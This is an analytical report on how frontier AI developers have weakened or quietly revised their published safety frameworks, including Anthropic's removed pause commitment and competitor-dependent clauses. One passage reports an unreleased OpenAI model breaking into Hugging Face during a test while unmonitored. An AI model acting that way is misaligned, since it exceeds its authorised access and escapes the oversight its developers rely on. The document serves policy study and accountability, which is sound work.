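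Weakening makes up only 48% of all material changes when additions are included, because the companies strengthened 77 commitments and added 173. They weakened roughly 43% of the commitments in earlier versions, left roughly 43% intact and strengthened 14%.

Neither share measures norm regression by itself. The 75% figure leaves out new commitments, so a company that replaced one broad promise with five specific ones would register only a loss. The 48% figure lets additions offset losses, so a company could make up for a lost promise to hold back by adding a few lines about internal reporting. Both figures also treat all commitments as equally important. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. In the same month, Anthropic removed its promise to pause training. Each change counts as one weakened commitment.

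The totals also depend heavily on Anthropic, whose two traced revisions account for 117 of the 306 changes. Without them, the weakening share is 67%. Naver's additions are probably overcounted, because its 2024 framework is public only as an English summary page. Judging whether the norm has eroded requires examining the content of the companies' changes.

### How a commitment gets weaker

Stelling and colleagues compared two pairs of versions in detail. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also replaced a promise to immediately notify law enforcement with a statement that it may notify them, and changed "would" to "may" in several other places.

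Changing "would" to "may" in a safety framework is easy to overlook, but it changes what an outsider can object to. Once a company says only that it "may" bring in external testers, it can choose not to without breaking its word. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test of a stable norm is whether people still identify non-compliance as such. That test can't be applied here, because leaving out the testers no longer counts as non-compliance.

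xAI later dropped a number as well. Until June 2026 its criterion for deployment was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models are honest. The company replaced this with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable, with a margin of security. One in two was hardly a demanding standard, but anyone with access to the model could have checked it. Meta had added a numerical MASK criterion of its own two months earlier, if only as an illustration, so companies had not generally given up on such numbers.

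DeepMind's September 2025 revision mostly removed detail. In version 2.0, the company listed four sources of information for monitoring a released model, including misuse attempts and continued testing of its safeguards, but in version 3.0 it referred only to "post-market monitoring". It had also promised to update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable, but now wrote that it might do so "if deemed necessary". It replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". It also made several threshold definitions less precise, including the one for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave itself room to weigh its own risks against those of competitors.

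Some of these edits may be harmless. A company that reorganises its committees has a good reason not to name them in a policy, and a general phrase can cover more than a list. All of the edits leave in place the principle that developers should assess, disclose and hold back, so they count as applicatory contestation. But a framework can keep all its headings and still lose most of what lets a reader predict the company's behaviour, which is the hollowing out that Lesch and colleagues warned about.

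OpenAI's 2025 revision made two changes that are missing from its twelve-item change log. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling external research and government access when it released models, but the revision retains only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. Under a new footnote, models distilled or fine-tuned from a model below the "high" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

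### Revisions that added more than they loosened

Some revisions broke the pattern by strengthening more commitments than they weakened. When Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework, it strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. It also introduced a new kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some risk areas (Google DeepMind, 2025). xAI's small revision of December 2025 was another exception.

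The appendix of thresholds in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds loss of control and harmful manipulation. However, nine of the thirteen material changes to Microsoft's existing commitments weakened them.

Meta expanded its framework the most. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, adds loss of control as a risk area and commits the company to publishing a preparedness report with each closed or open release of a frontier model. It also names the executives responsible for decisions and describes protections for employees who report non-compliance. Meta lowered its risk thresholds as well. To reach the high or critical level, a model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which Meta defines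 as being an essential controlling factor. Now it only has to "substantially contribute", or be a material factor, so more models should qualify.

However, the measures required at those levels became more permissive. According to the change log, the measure at the critical threshold went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The second change may make little practical difference, because Meta's old rule already called for safeguards that would bring a high-risk model down to moderate risk. The new rule also requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. Zhu coded the second change as both stricter and more permissive.

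The change at the critical threshold looks more important. In the earlier version, the *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the risk could not be mitigated. The Seoul signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all in that situation. The matching sentence in Meta's new version refers readers to a table of measures and omits the words about stopping. Readers can still infer a duty to stop, since Meta allows itself to proceed only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. By Zhu's count, Meta's revision was among the least regressive of the twelve, but it still blurred one of the clearest promises to hold back.

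Meta had also made an earlier change. By late March 2025, it had replaced the file containing its first framework with an edited one that kept the same version number. The original covered models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, as the Seoul commitments do, but the edited text covered only models that exceed them. The 2026 change log quotes the narrower wording as the old definition and does not record the edit. Zhu found nine such replacements across the companies' files. Most only fixed typos or links, and the two material differences were both in Meta's files.

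### What the companies told their readers

Zhu calls undisclosed change "silent revision." Zhu classified each material change by what someone would learn from reading only the company's own account of the revision. A change was announced if that reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. It was silent if the account met neither test.

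Suppose that a revision contains M material changes, of which S are silent and P partially announced. The silent revision rate then comes in two forms:

- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

OpenAI's 2025 revision, for example, made 42 material changes. Its change log and announcement fully identified 18, partially identified 14 and omitted 10. The strict rate, which includes the partially identified changes, is (10 + 14) / 42, or 57%, and the lenient rate is 10 / 42, or 24%.

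Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, 64% of the 392 material changes were silent by the strict measure and 30% by the lenient one. The gap is large because companies often described changes by theme. A reader would learn that something about safeguards had changed, for example, but would have to compare the texts to find out what. The rates also depend on what is counted. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

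xAI is missing from these figures because it published no account of any of its four revisions. If its 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71%, so the headline figure understates how much a reader of all seven companies' accounts would miss.

Companies were silent about weakening a commitment more often than about strengthening one by the strict measure (70% against 52%), but only slightly more often by the lenient measure (33% against 30%). They mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to make clear what had changed. For example, Microsoft's change log has an entry on "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which does not show that reviews became less frequent.

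The asymmetry appears in seven of the eight revisions. Some of these contain only two or four strengthened commitments, so comparisons within a single revision are rough. The statistical test for the pooled difference also treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision have the same author and are described in the same account. DeepMind 3.1 is striking because it was otherwise an improvement, yet the company clearly announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings.

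Meta's revision shows that even an announced change can be hard to find. The change log in the framework's appendix plainly states the new consequences at each threshold, so Zhu counted the change at the high threshold as announced. But the post that introduced the framework, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), described the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous" and left out the loosened consequences.

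### How far to trust the coding

Much of this rests on judgement, and many of the judgements came from language models. A version of Anthropic's Claude assisted with the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the others after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. The same model coded all the entries three more times without access to the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where any of these runs differed from the existing code, had fresh copies of the model code them blind, and settled the remaining disagreements.

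The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among the three runs was 0.90 or higher on whether a change was material and on its direction, and 0.76 to 0.80 on whether the company had announced it. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Their agreement with Zhu's codes was 0.92 or higher on materiality and direction but only about 0.6 on announcement, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considers the minimum for tentative conclusions.

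The finding about weakening is more reliable than the finding about silence. Rechecking moved the weakening share only from 77% to 75% and the strict silent rate from 67% to 64%, but the lenient silent rate fell from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate is best treated as a rough estimate because it depends heavily on how generously the coder counts partial mentions.

A more basic problem is that Zhu was the only human involved in the coding. Zhu wrote the rules, had a hypothesis about the result and decided the disputed cases. The model coders all came from one family, so they may make the same errors, and the company that makes them is one of those under study. Zhu acknowledges the lack of an independent human coder and has released the texts and codes so that others can repeat the work. Stelling and colleagues found similar weakening in the two revisions they compared, but Zhu used some of their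 examples to calibrate the coding, so their findings only partly confirm Zhu's.

### Innocent explanations

A company that weakens the text of its safety framework has not necessarily become less committed to safety. Stelling and colleagues point out that the company may have learned its original promises were badly calibrated. It may also have changed only what it discloses, perhaps while making its internal practice stricter.

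Developers do sometimes learn from experience and adopt stricter rules, as OpenAI did, at least on monitoring. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model might meet the company's critical threshold for cyber capability. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model was not being monitored because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI then made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing.

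Learning explains some of the weakenings poorly, though. If Google DeepMind had discovered that its old definition of a threshold was wrong, one would expect a better definition, but in several places it published a vaguer one. The company described its definitions as "sharpened" to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. That may be true of the set as a whole, but it is hard to reconcile with the loss of detail in individual definitions. New knowledge about risk also doesn't explain why xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout a document.

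Companies may have weakened their frameworks because the first versions were too ambitious. They wrote several of them quickly, to meet a summit deadline and before they had much experience of applying such rules. If this were the main cause, weakening should be concentrated in each company's first revision. In Zhu's data, it was almost as common in later revisions (121 of 164 changes to existing commitments, or 74%) as in first revisions (109 of 142, or 77%). At Anthropic, the share of weakenings rose from 82% in its first revision to 93% in the move to version 3.0. This doesn't rule the explanation out, since a company might need several attempts to correct an overambitious draft, or might discover that a commitment is too demanding only when its models approach a threshold.

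The possibility that developers changed only what they disclose is the hardest to test, because outsiders can't see internal practice. A developer that tests as carefully as ever but discloses less has still retreated from part of the norm, which includes publishing methods and results.

Zhu considers why weakenings in particular would go unannounced. Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster described "structural secrecy", in which specialisation keeps anyone in an organisation from seeing the whole of what it is doing. This would explain why change logs are patchy, because the people writing them would record the changes they had in mind and miss the rest. It would not explain why they miss weakenings more often. Zhu thinks research on organisations whose public image diverges from what they do fits better, since such an organisation would publicise what it adds and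 keep quiet about what it loosens. But Zhu also notes that the people writing change logs may just be enthusiastic about their new tools, and makes no claim about intent.

Stelling and colleagues argue that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. They contrast the unexplained edits with Anthropic's version 3.0, which came with a long public justification. But Zhu found that Anthropic did not mention 27 of that version's 86 material changes at all, including the end of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

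### The proposal to list every change

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, which would require developers to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The European Union and California already require some explanation of revisions, but a company can satisfy those rules with a general account of how or why its framework changed. The strict rate of silence did not fall after California's law took effect in January 2026. It was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it, but these are too few revisions to show whether the law had any effect.

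The best argument for the proposal is that auditors who work only from the current framework accept every unnoticed weakening as the new standard. With a list, they could also ask what the company used to promise. The EU's AI Office already receives updated frameworks from the companies that signed its code of practice, so Zhu suggests that the office could calculate the silent revision rate for those companies now.

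The evidence that lists make revisions easier to follow is weaker than the argument for them. Itemised change logs had a strict silent rate of 61%, compared with 70% for narrative accounts, a difference that could be due to chance. Accounts with more items tended to omit less, but this relationship nearly disappears when the number of items is measured relative to the number of changes.

The strongest support comes from redlines, which mark every difference between two texts. Anthropic published one for five of the eight revisions in Zhu's list, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu traced one redlined revision in full and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, as any redline would, but the prose summaries published with it did not fully identify two of them. A redline doesn't show which edits matter or whether they loosen anything, and Anthropic published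 nothing that gave the direction of those two changes. Zhu would accept a redline as meeting the duty, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to state direction. A redline with a short list of material changes would work better.

A list of changes is also of limited use if the old text is gone. Anthropic keeps a detailed change log for a separate compliance document, but when Zhu looked, the three earlier versions were no longer on the site that hosts it, so nobody outside the company could check the log against them. The duty would therefore have to include keeping old versions public. Someone would also have to decide which changes count as material. If the developer decided, it might still treat a change like Meta's removal of the words "match or" as a minor edit.

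## Anthropic's removed pause commitment and clauses tied to competitors

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training when its safeguards were not ready. It had made that promise in 2023 and urged competitors to copy it, so the change could affect the norm more than most of the weakenings Zhu counted. Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stops alone may leave development to careless ones. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

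### The duty to pause before version 3.0

In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the change, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed level 3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve a stopgap that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. Meanwhile, it would not train any equally or more capable model. If a model in training reached that level, Anthropic would pause its training until the security measures were in place.

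This duty was narrower than the general promise. Only missing security measures triggered the pause, and a footnote allowed training to continue once the weights were secure, even if the protections against misuse were unfinished. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete weights, because stopgaps would be available. It had not yet defined the level 4 safeguards, though it promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold.

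Another footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate.

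*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces this clause to version 2.0, from October 2024. The clause replaced the emergency exception of 2023, which had covered little more than a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic's changelog describes eleven notable changes in version 2.0 but does not mention the new clause. Sixteen months before version 3.0, therefore, Anthropic had already made its commitment depend on its competitors, while many people continued to treat it as binding.

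### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Stopgaps, then withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights; a pause in training until security is in place | No general duty to stop; a duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
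| Safeguards for more dangerous future models | Required of Anthropic, but largely undefined | Recommended to the industry; Anthropic promises less for itself |
| Effect of competitors | A competitor's weak safeguards could justify lowering Anthropic's | Competitors' strong safeguards, or a clear lead for Anthropic, create a duty to delay |
| Published assessments | Summaries of capability and safeguards reports when a model is released | Risk Reports every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
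| Outside checks | Expert input and a roughly annual review of procedures | The annual review, plus public review of Risk Reports in narrow circumstances |

The gap between the two sets of measures is widest for the most dangerous models. If a model could help an expert team create a biological weapon far deadlier than past pandemics, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would gain little from using or stealing it. This would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. Anthropic itself promises to extend protections at least as strong as its own level 3 measures to more uses of the model, and to tell policymakers about the most worrying threats.

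Anthropic also added two kinds of publication. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower one merely because it failed to reach it. It has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, and met that goal in October 2026, almost three months early. To meet the goal, the system had to find more such flaws than the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. This is real progress on a goal the company was only moderately confident of meeting, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

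In a Risk Report, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. If it goes ahead partly because competitors' models are just as dangerous, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that comparison plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the existing risk.

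External review is mandatory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. In version 3.0, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but cannot block a release.

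The conditions for delay are in an appendix on competitors, which covers three situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
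- **All relevant competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match a significant improvement at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

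Version 2.2 held Anthropic to strict requirements unless it had a reason to relax them, whereas the current version sets looser requirements that Anthropic has to tighten only if it has evidence about competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies, and such uncertainty used to favour restraint. The appendix also leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are roughly level and at least one has poor safeguards.

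### Changes from version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment even in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had stopped it from pausing. The sentence signals that a pause remains possible, but it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken a promise to consider pausing.

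Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and required Anthropic to get the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. This partly fixes a weakness in version 3.0, which let Anthropic avoid mandatory review as long as it judged that its models were not highly capable. However, a review that the trust requests may be private. Version 3.3 mainly revised Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

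Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, now requires the company to reveal the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report. But Anthropic no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. It said that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That concern is reasonable, but Anthropic had also presented employees' access to the full text as a check on its redactions.

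The three situations in the appendix have stayed the same, but Anthropic changed the meaning of "highly capable" by redefining the underlying threshold for automated AI research in versions 3.1 and 3.4. Both duties to delay depend on that term, so each new definition also changes when Anthropic might have to stop.

### Why Anthropic thinks a lone pause could backfire

Anthropic said the original policy had partly worked. The level 3 requirements had pushed the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and it put all the level 3 safeguards into operation in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

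Anthropic had also expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this had not happened. It was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Meanwhile, the political climate in the United States had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

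The safeguards for later levels also looked too demanding for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

From this, Anthropic drew its main argument, that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one pauses while the others continue with weak protections, the least careful will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened and said it was preparing for a likely future. The argument is therefore a forecast about competition at higher levels, and the company's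 experience at level 3, where it met its own requirements alone, does not support it.

Williams and Freund report another justification, which is that the old rules discouraged honesty, because a company that admitted its model had crossed a high threshold would face very expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing that penalty might make companies more candid, but they would also have less reason to reduce the risks they report.

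### When pausing alone helps

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Two developers, Careful and Rival, each have a model that is almost ready for release. Careful's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next year, and a pause to install safeguards would cut this to 0.5%. Rival's model has a 4% chance. Adding chances this small gives a good approximation of the total risk.

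| What happens | Risk from Careful | Risk from Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pauses | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Careful pauses and Rival gains little | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Careful pauses and Rival gains a lot | 0.5% | 7% | 7.5% |
| Careful pauses and Rival follows | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |

The pause lowers Careful's risk by 1.5 percentage points, so it reduces total risk if it raises Rival's by less than that. Rival's risk could rise if, for example, customers, staff and investors moved to Rival and it built a more dangerous successor sooner. Rival might also miss out on safety techniques that Careful would have developed. The pause raises total risk if these effects are large, as in the third row, but reduces it if they are small, even though Rival never slows down.

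The case for a lone pause also depends on the kind of risk, and it is weaker for misuse than for loss of control. Suppose that 1.2 of the 1.5 points come from attackers who would use Rival's model instead. Those 1.2 points then move to Rival, and with the half point from the second row the total becomes 6.2%, slightly worse than no pause. The risk of an accident that could happen only with Careful's own model would not move to Rival.

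Careful's position in the race also matters. If it is six months ahead and needs three months to finish its safeguards, Rival has little chance to benefit from the delay. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead rests on this reasoning. Continuing also has a downside, since a leading company may push its competitors to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, although he thinks it also gives a company more power to pull others towards safer practices.

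Finally, a pause may persuade others. If Rival follows with probability *p*, and otherwise gains a lot, the expected total is 1.5*p* + 7.5(1 − *p*), which is below 6 when *p* is greater than one in four. So a lone pause that would probably backfire could still be worth attempting if there was a fair chance that Rival, or a government acting on Rival, would respond. Williams and Freund think that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led others to act. Nobody knows how likely this was, because Anthropic never had to pause.

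Anthropic is therefore right that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. But this supports an exception for cases where a pause would do more harm than good, and the company also removed the duty to pause in many other cases. If Rival were level with Careful, had poor safeguards and stood to gain little from the pause, pausing would help, but the appendix would not require it. Careful would also be a poor judge of how much Rival would gain, because a high estimate would let Careful keep selling its own model.

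### OpenAI's clause, and similar provisions elsewhere

OpenAI introduced its competitor clause with version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, subject to four conditions:

1. It must first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has really changed.
2. It must acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment.
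3. It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

OpenAI's announcement does not specify what the safeguards must be more protective than, though the obvious reading is the competitor's safeguards. On that reading, the fourth condition is weak, because a developer could meet it with safeguards only slightly better than those of a very careless competitor. The third condition limits the clause more, but OpenAI itself makes the assessment it requires.

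In some respects OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote. OpenAI can use its clause only after a competitor has released a system, whereas Anthropic could have used its footnote when another developer was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI must also find that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise, while Anthropic only assumed that its own contribution would be small. However, Anthropic promised to lobby for regulation. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after it was published. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks, but it has since announced a rewrite, so the clause may change.

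Google DeepMind and Meta have also taken competitors into account. DeepMind's September 2025 revision allowed it to weigh its own risks against those of competitors. Meta's original thresholds depended on competitors less directly. A model would hardly "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it offered attackers nothing beyond what a competitor's model already gave them, so a careless competitor could have made those thresholds harder to reach. Meta weakened that link when it lowered the thresholds in April 2026.

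### How standards could fall one after another

Competitor clauses may be harmless when only one company has them but dangerous when several do. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, developer A might score 90 and developer B 80 (these numbers are invented). A newcomer then releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 40. B invokes its clause and drops to 45, still above the newcomer. A then invokes its own clause in response to B and drops to 50. Each company has stayed above the competitor it was reacting to, yet the best safeguards in the industry have fallen from 90 to 50.

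The fall ends there, because the newcomer has no weaker competitor to cite. Such clauses tie everyone to the weakest developer, and standards drop again only when a weaker one appears. Mistaken beliefs about competitors' safeguards could lower standards further. Suppose that A and B both start at 90, each thinks the other's safeguards are 15 points worse than they are, and each aims to stay 5 points above the other. A believes that B is at 75 and moves to 80. B then believes that A is at 65 and moves to 70. Each company moves to 10 points below the other's real score, so both keep falling, although neither began with poor safeguards. Such errors are plausible because companies keep many details of their security secret.

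OpenAI's condition on overall risk might not stop the decline, because many adjustments that each add a little risk could together add a lot. Measuring every adjustment against the same starting point, instead of the most recent state of the industry, would help. Anthropic still does something like this when it tests for dangerous abilities. In version 2.2 it compared what attackers could do with its model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, and in version 3.4 it uses the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison for new biological and chemical weapons. This prevents competitors' progress from making a dangerous ability look normal, but it does not determine what Anthropic must do once it finds that ability.

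Independent confirmation of a competitor's safeguards would reduce errors, and a company would have to justify its exception again if the exception had an expiry date. Acknowledging an exception publicly, as OpenAI already promises to do, gives others a chance to object before the next company follows. A legal minimum for all developers would be more reliable, since no company could use a competitor's carelessness to justify going below it.

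Anthropic's new appendix could in principle raise safety standards, because a company that improves its safeguards may oblige Anthropic to do the same. But one competitor's good safeguards require Anthropic to delay only if all the others with comparable models have them too. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises without adopting anything like Risk Reports. Two months later, Meta removed its explicit language about stopping development, though the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic influenced it.

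### A broken promise or an unworkable one

Critics argue that a commitment to pause matters most when a competitor is close behind and a company would prefer to carry on, and that Anthropic gave up its commitment because of exactly that prospect. In 2023 the company had considered competition, ruled it out as grounds for loosening the restrictions, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. As late as May 2025 it wrote that its required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning, but nine months later it argued that the higher levels might be impossible to reach alone.

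Anthropic had also benefited from its reputation in the meantime. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. According to Williams and Freund, many people thought the pause commitment was binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them. An exception in a footnote is a poor answer to those people, because Anthropic put the promise at the front of the document. If Anthropic could let them rely on one promise and then withdraw it, they have less reason to trust the roadmap, which it openly describes as non-binding.

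The best defence is that Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026, when no pause was due. The company published its reasons then, though it could have waited for a crisis and used the footnote. It kept its existing safeguards. If Anthropic was right that a lone pause would increase the danger, keeping the promise would have harmed the people it was meant to protect. A promise that a company does not expect to keep also misleads people who plan around it.

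Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment and honoured it, which Anthropic believed would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and relied on the exception, which would have encouraged it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the commitment, say so and add other measures, which they consider preferable. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but they became more positive after studying it, particularly because they think the roadmap and Risk Reports make the company more transparent. Losing the pause commitment worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

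The defence is convincing about the danger of an unconditional duty, but it does not address the complaint that Anthropic let people believe the duty was firmer than it was. It also does not explain well why the company kept so little. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, or required board approval to release models above a certain capability. Neither measure would have stopped the company from competing. They add that if Anthropic believes collective action is the real problem, it should push harder for regulation than it seemed to be doing in early 2026.

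Amodei's essay, published that November, partly addresses this last point. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also argues for slowing down, and proposes legislation that would set the pace of development across the industry.

### Application or validity

The changes in Version 3.0 should be classified separately. Anthropic strengthened parts of its duty to assess and disclose by publishing an overall judgement of risk and covering some models it never releases. Its complaint that thresholds are ambiguous is ordinary applicatory contestation, because it concerns how to tell when a rule applies.

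The removed duty to pause is harder to classify. Anthropic justifies the removal by appealing to the norm's own purpose, saying that a lone pause might make catastrophe more likely. It still says that developers should hold back dangerous models, as long as enough of them do so together. In Stimmer's terms, the company and its critics agree on the frame (preventing catastrophe) but disagree on the claim (that one company should stop by itself). She would call this norm recognition, a step back from when they appeared to agree on both.

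Other features point towards validity contestation. Each Seoul signatory's promise to hold back has no exception for what competitors do, but Anthropic now denies that such a duty binds one developer alone. This moves the duty from each company to the companies as a group, which has no way of deciding to stop. The exception also has no end date and lasts until the industry or the law changes, so in practice it has become the rule.

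Lesch and colleagues classified the American torture memos by asking what would follow if people accepted them. If every developer accepted Anthropic's reasoning and none had a clear lead, each could wait for the others and nobody would have to hold back. The comparison is imperfect, because the torture ban is absolute and the AI norm has allowed exceptions from the beginning, but it shows that the change goes further than a dispute about a test or a threshold. The case therefore falls on the border between the two types of contestation, because Anthropic affirms the goal but contests the validity of the duty for a single company.

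Anthropic's conduct could move the case to either side of that line. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company decided to delay its next frontier model by six weeks. That decision fits the milder reading, in which one company can still owe some restraint. If Anthropic had a clear lead and an unsafe model and still refused to wait, the argument about competitors would no longer explain its choice, and it would be rejecting the duty itself.

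## How risk thresholds are reinterpreted when models approach them

A developer can weaken its framework without changing the text by deciding that a threshold does not apply to its newest model. To apply a threshold, people at the company have to settle what it means, choose tests, interpret the results, decide whether the planned use counts as a release, and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. These judgements are unavoidable, but the company could make every one of them in its own favour and still report that it had followed the policy.

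### The wording of the threshold

Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the pace of progress as an example in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It removed the figure in September 2025, in a revision that it said "sharpened" its definitions. If DeepMind's models later made research two and a half times as fast, critics could have cited the old example to argue that the models had crossed the threshold. Now that the threshold includes no number, DeepMind can answer that the speed-up is not yet large enough.

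Numerical thresholds can also be ambiguous. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic set its research threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. That is probably the higher bar. If AI doubled researchers' output but they still had to wait for computing power to run their experiments, capabilities might improve only 30% faster (an invented figure), and the model would meet the productivity threshold but not the one Anthropic chose. Anthropic was responding to readers, though, and it published its reason and a redline.

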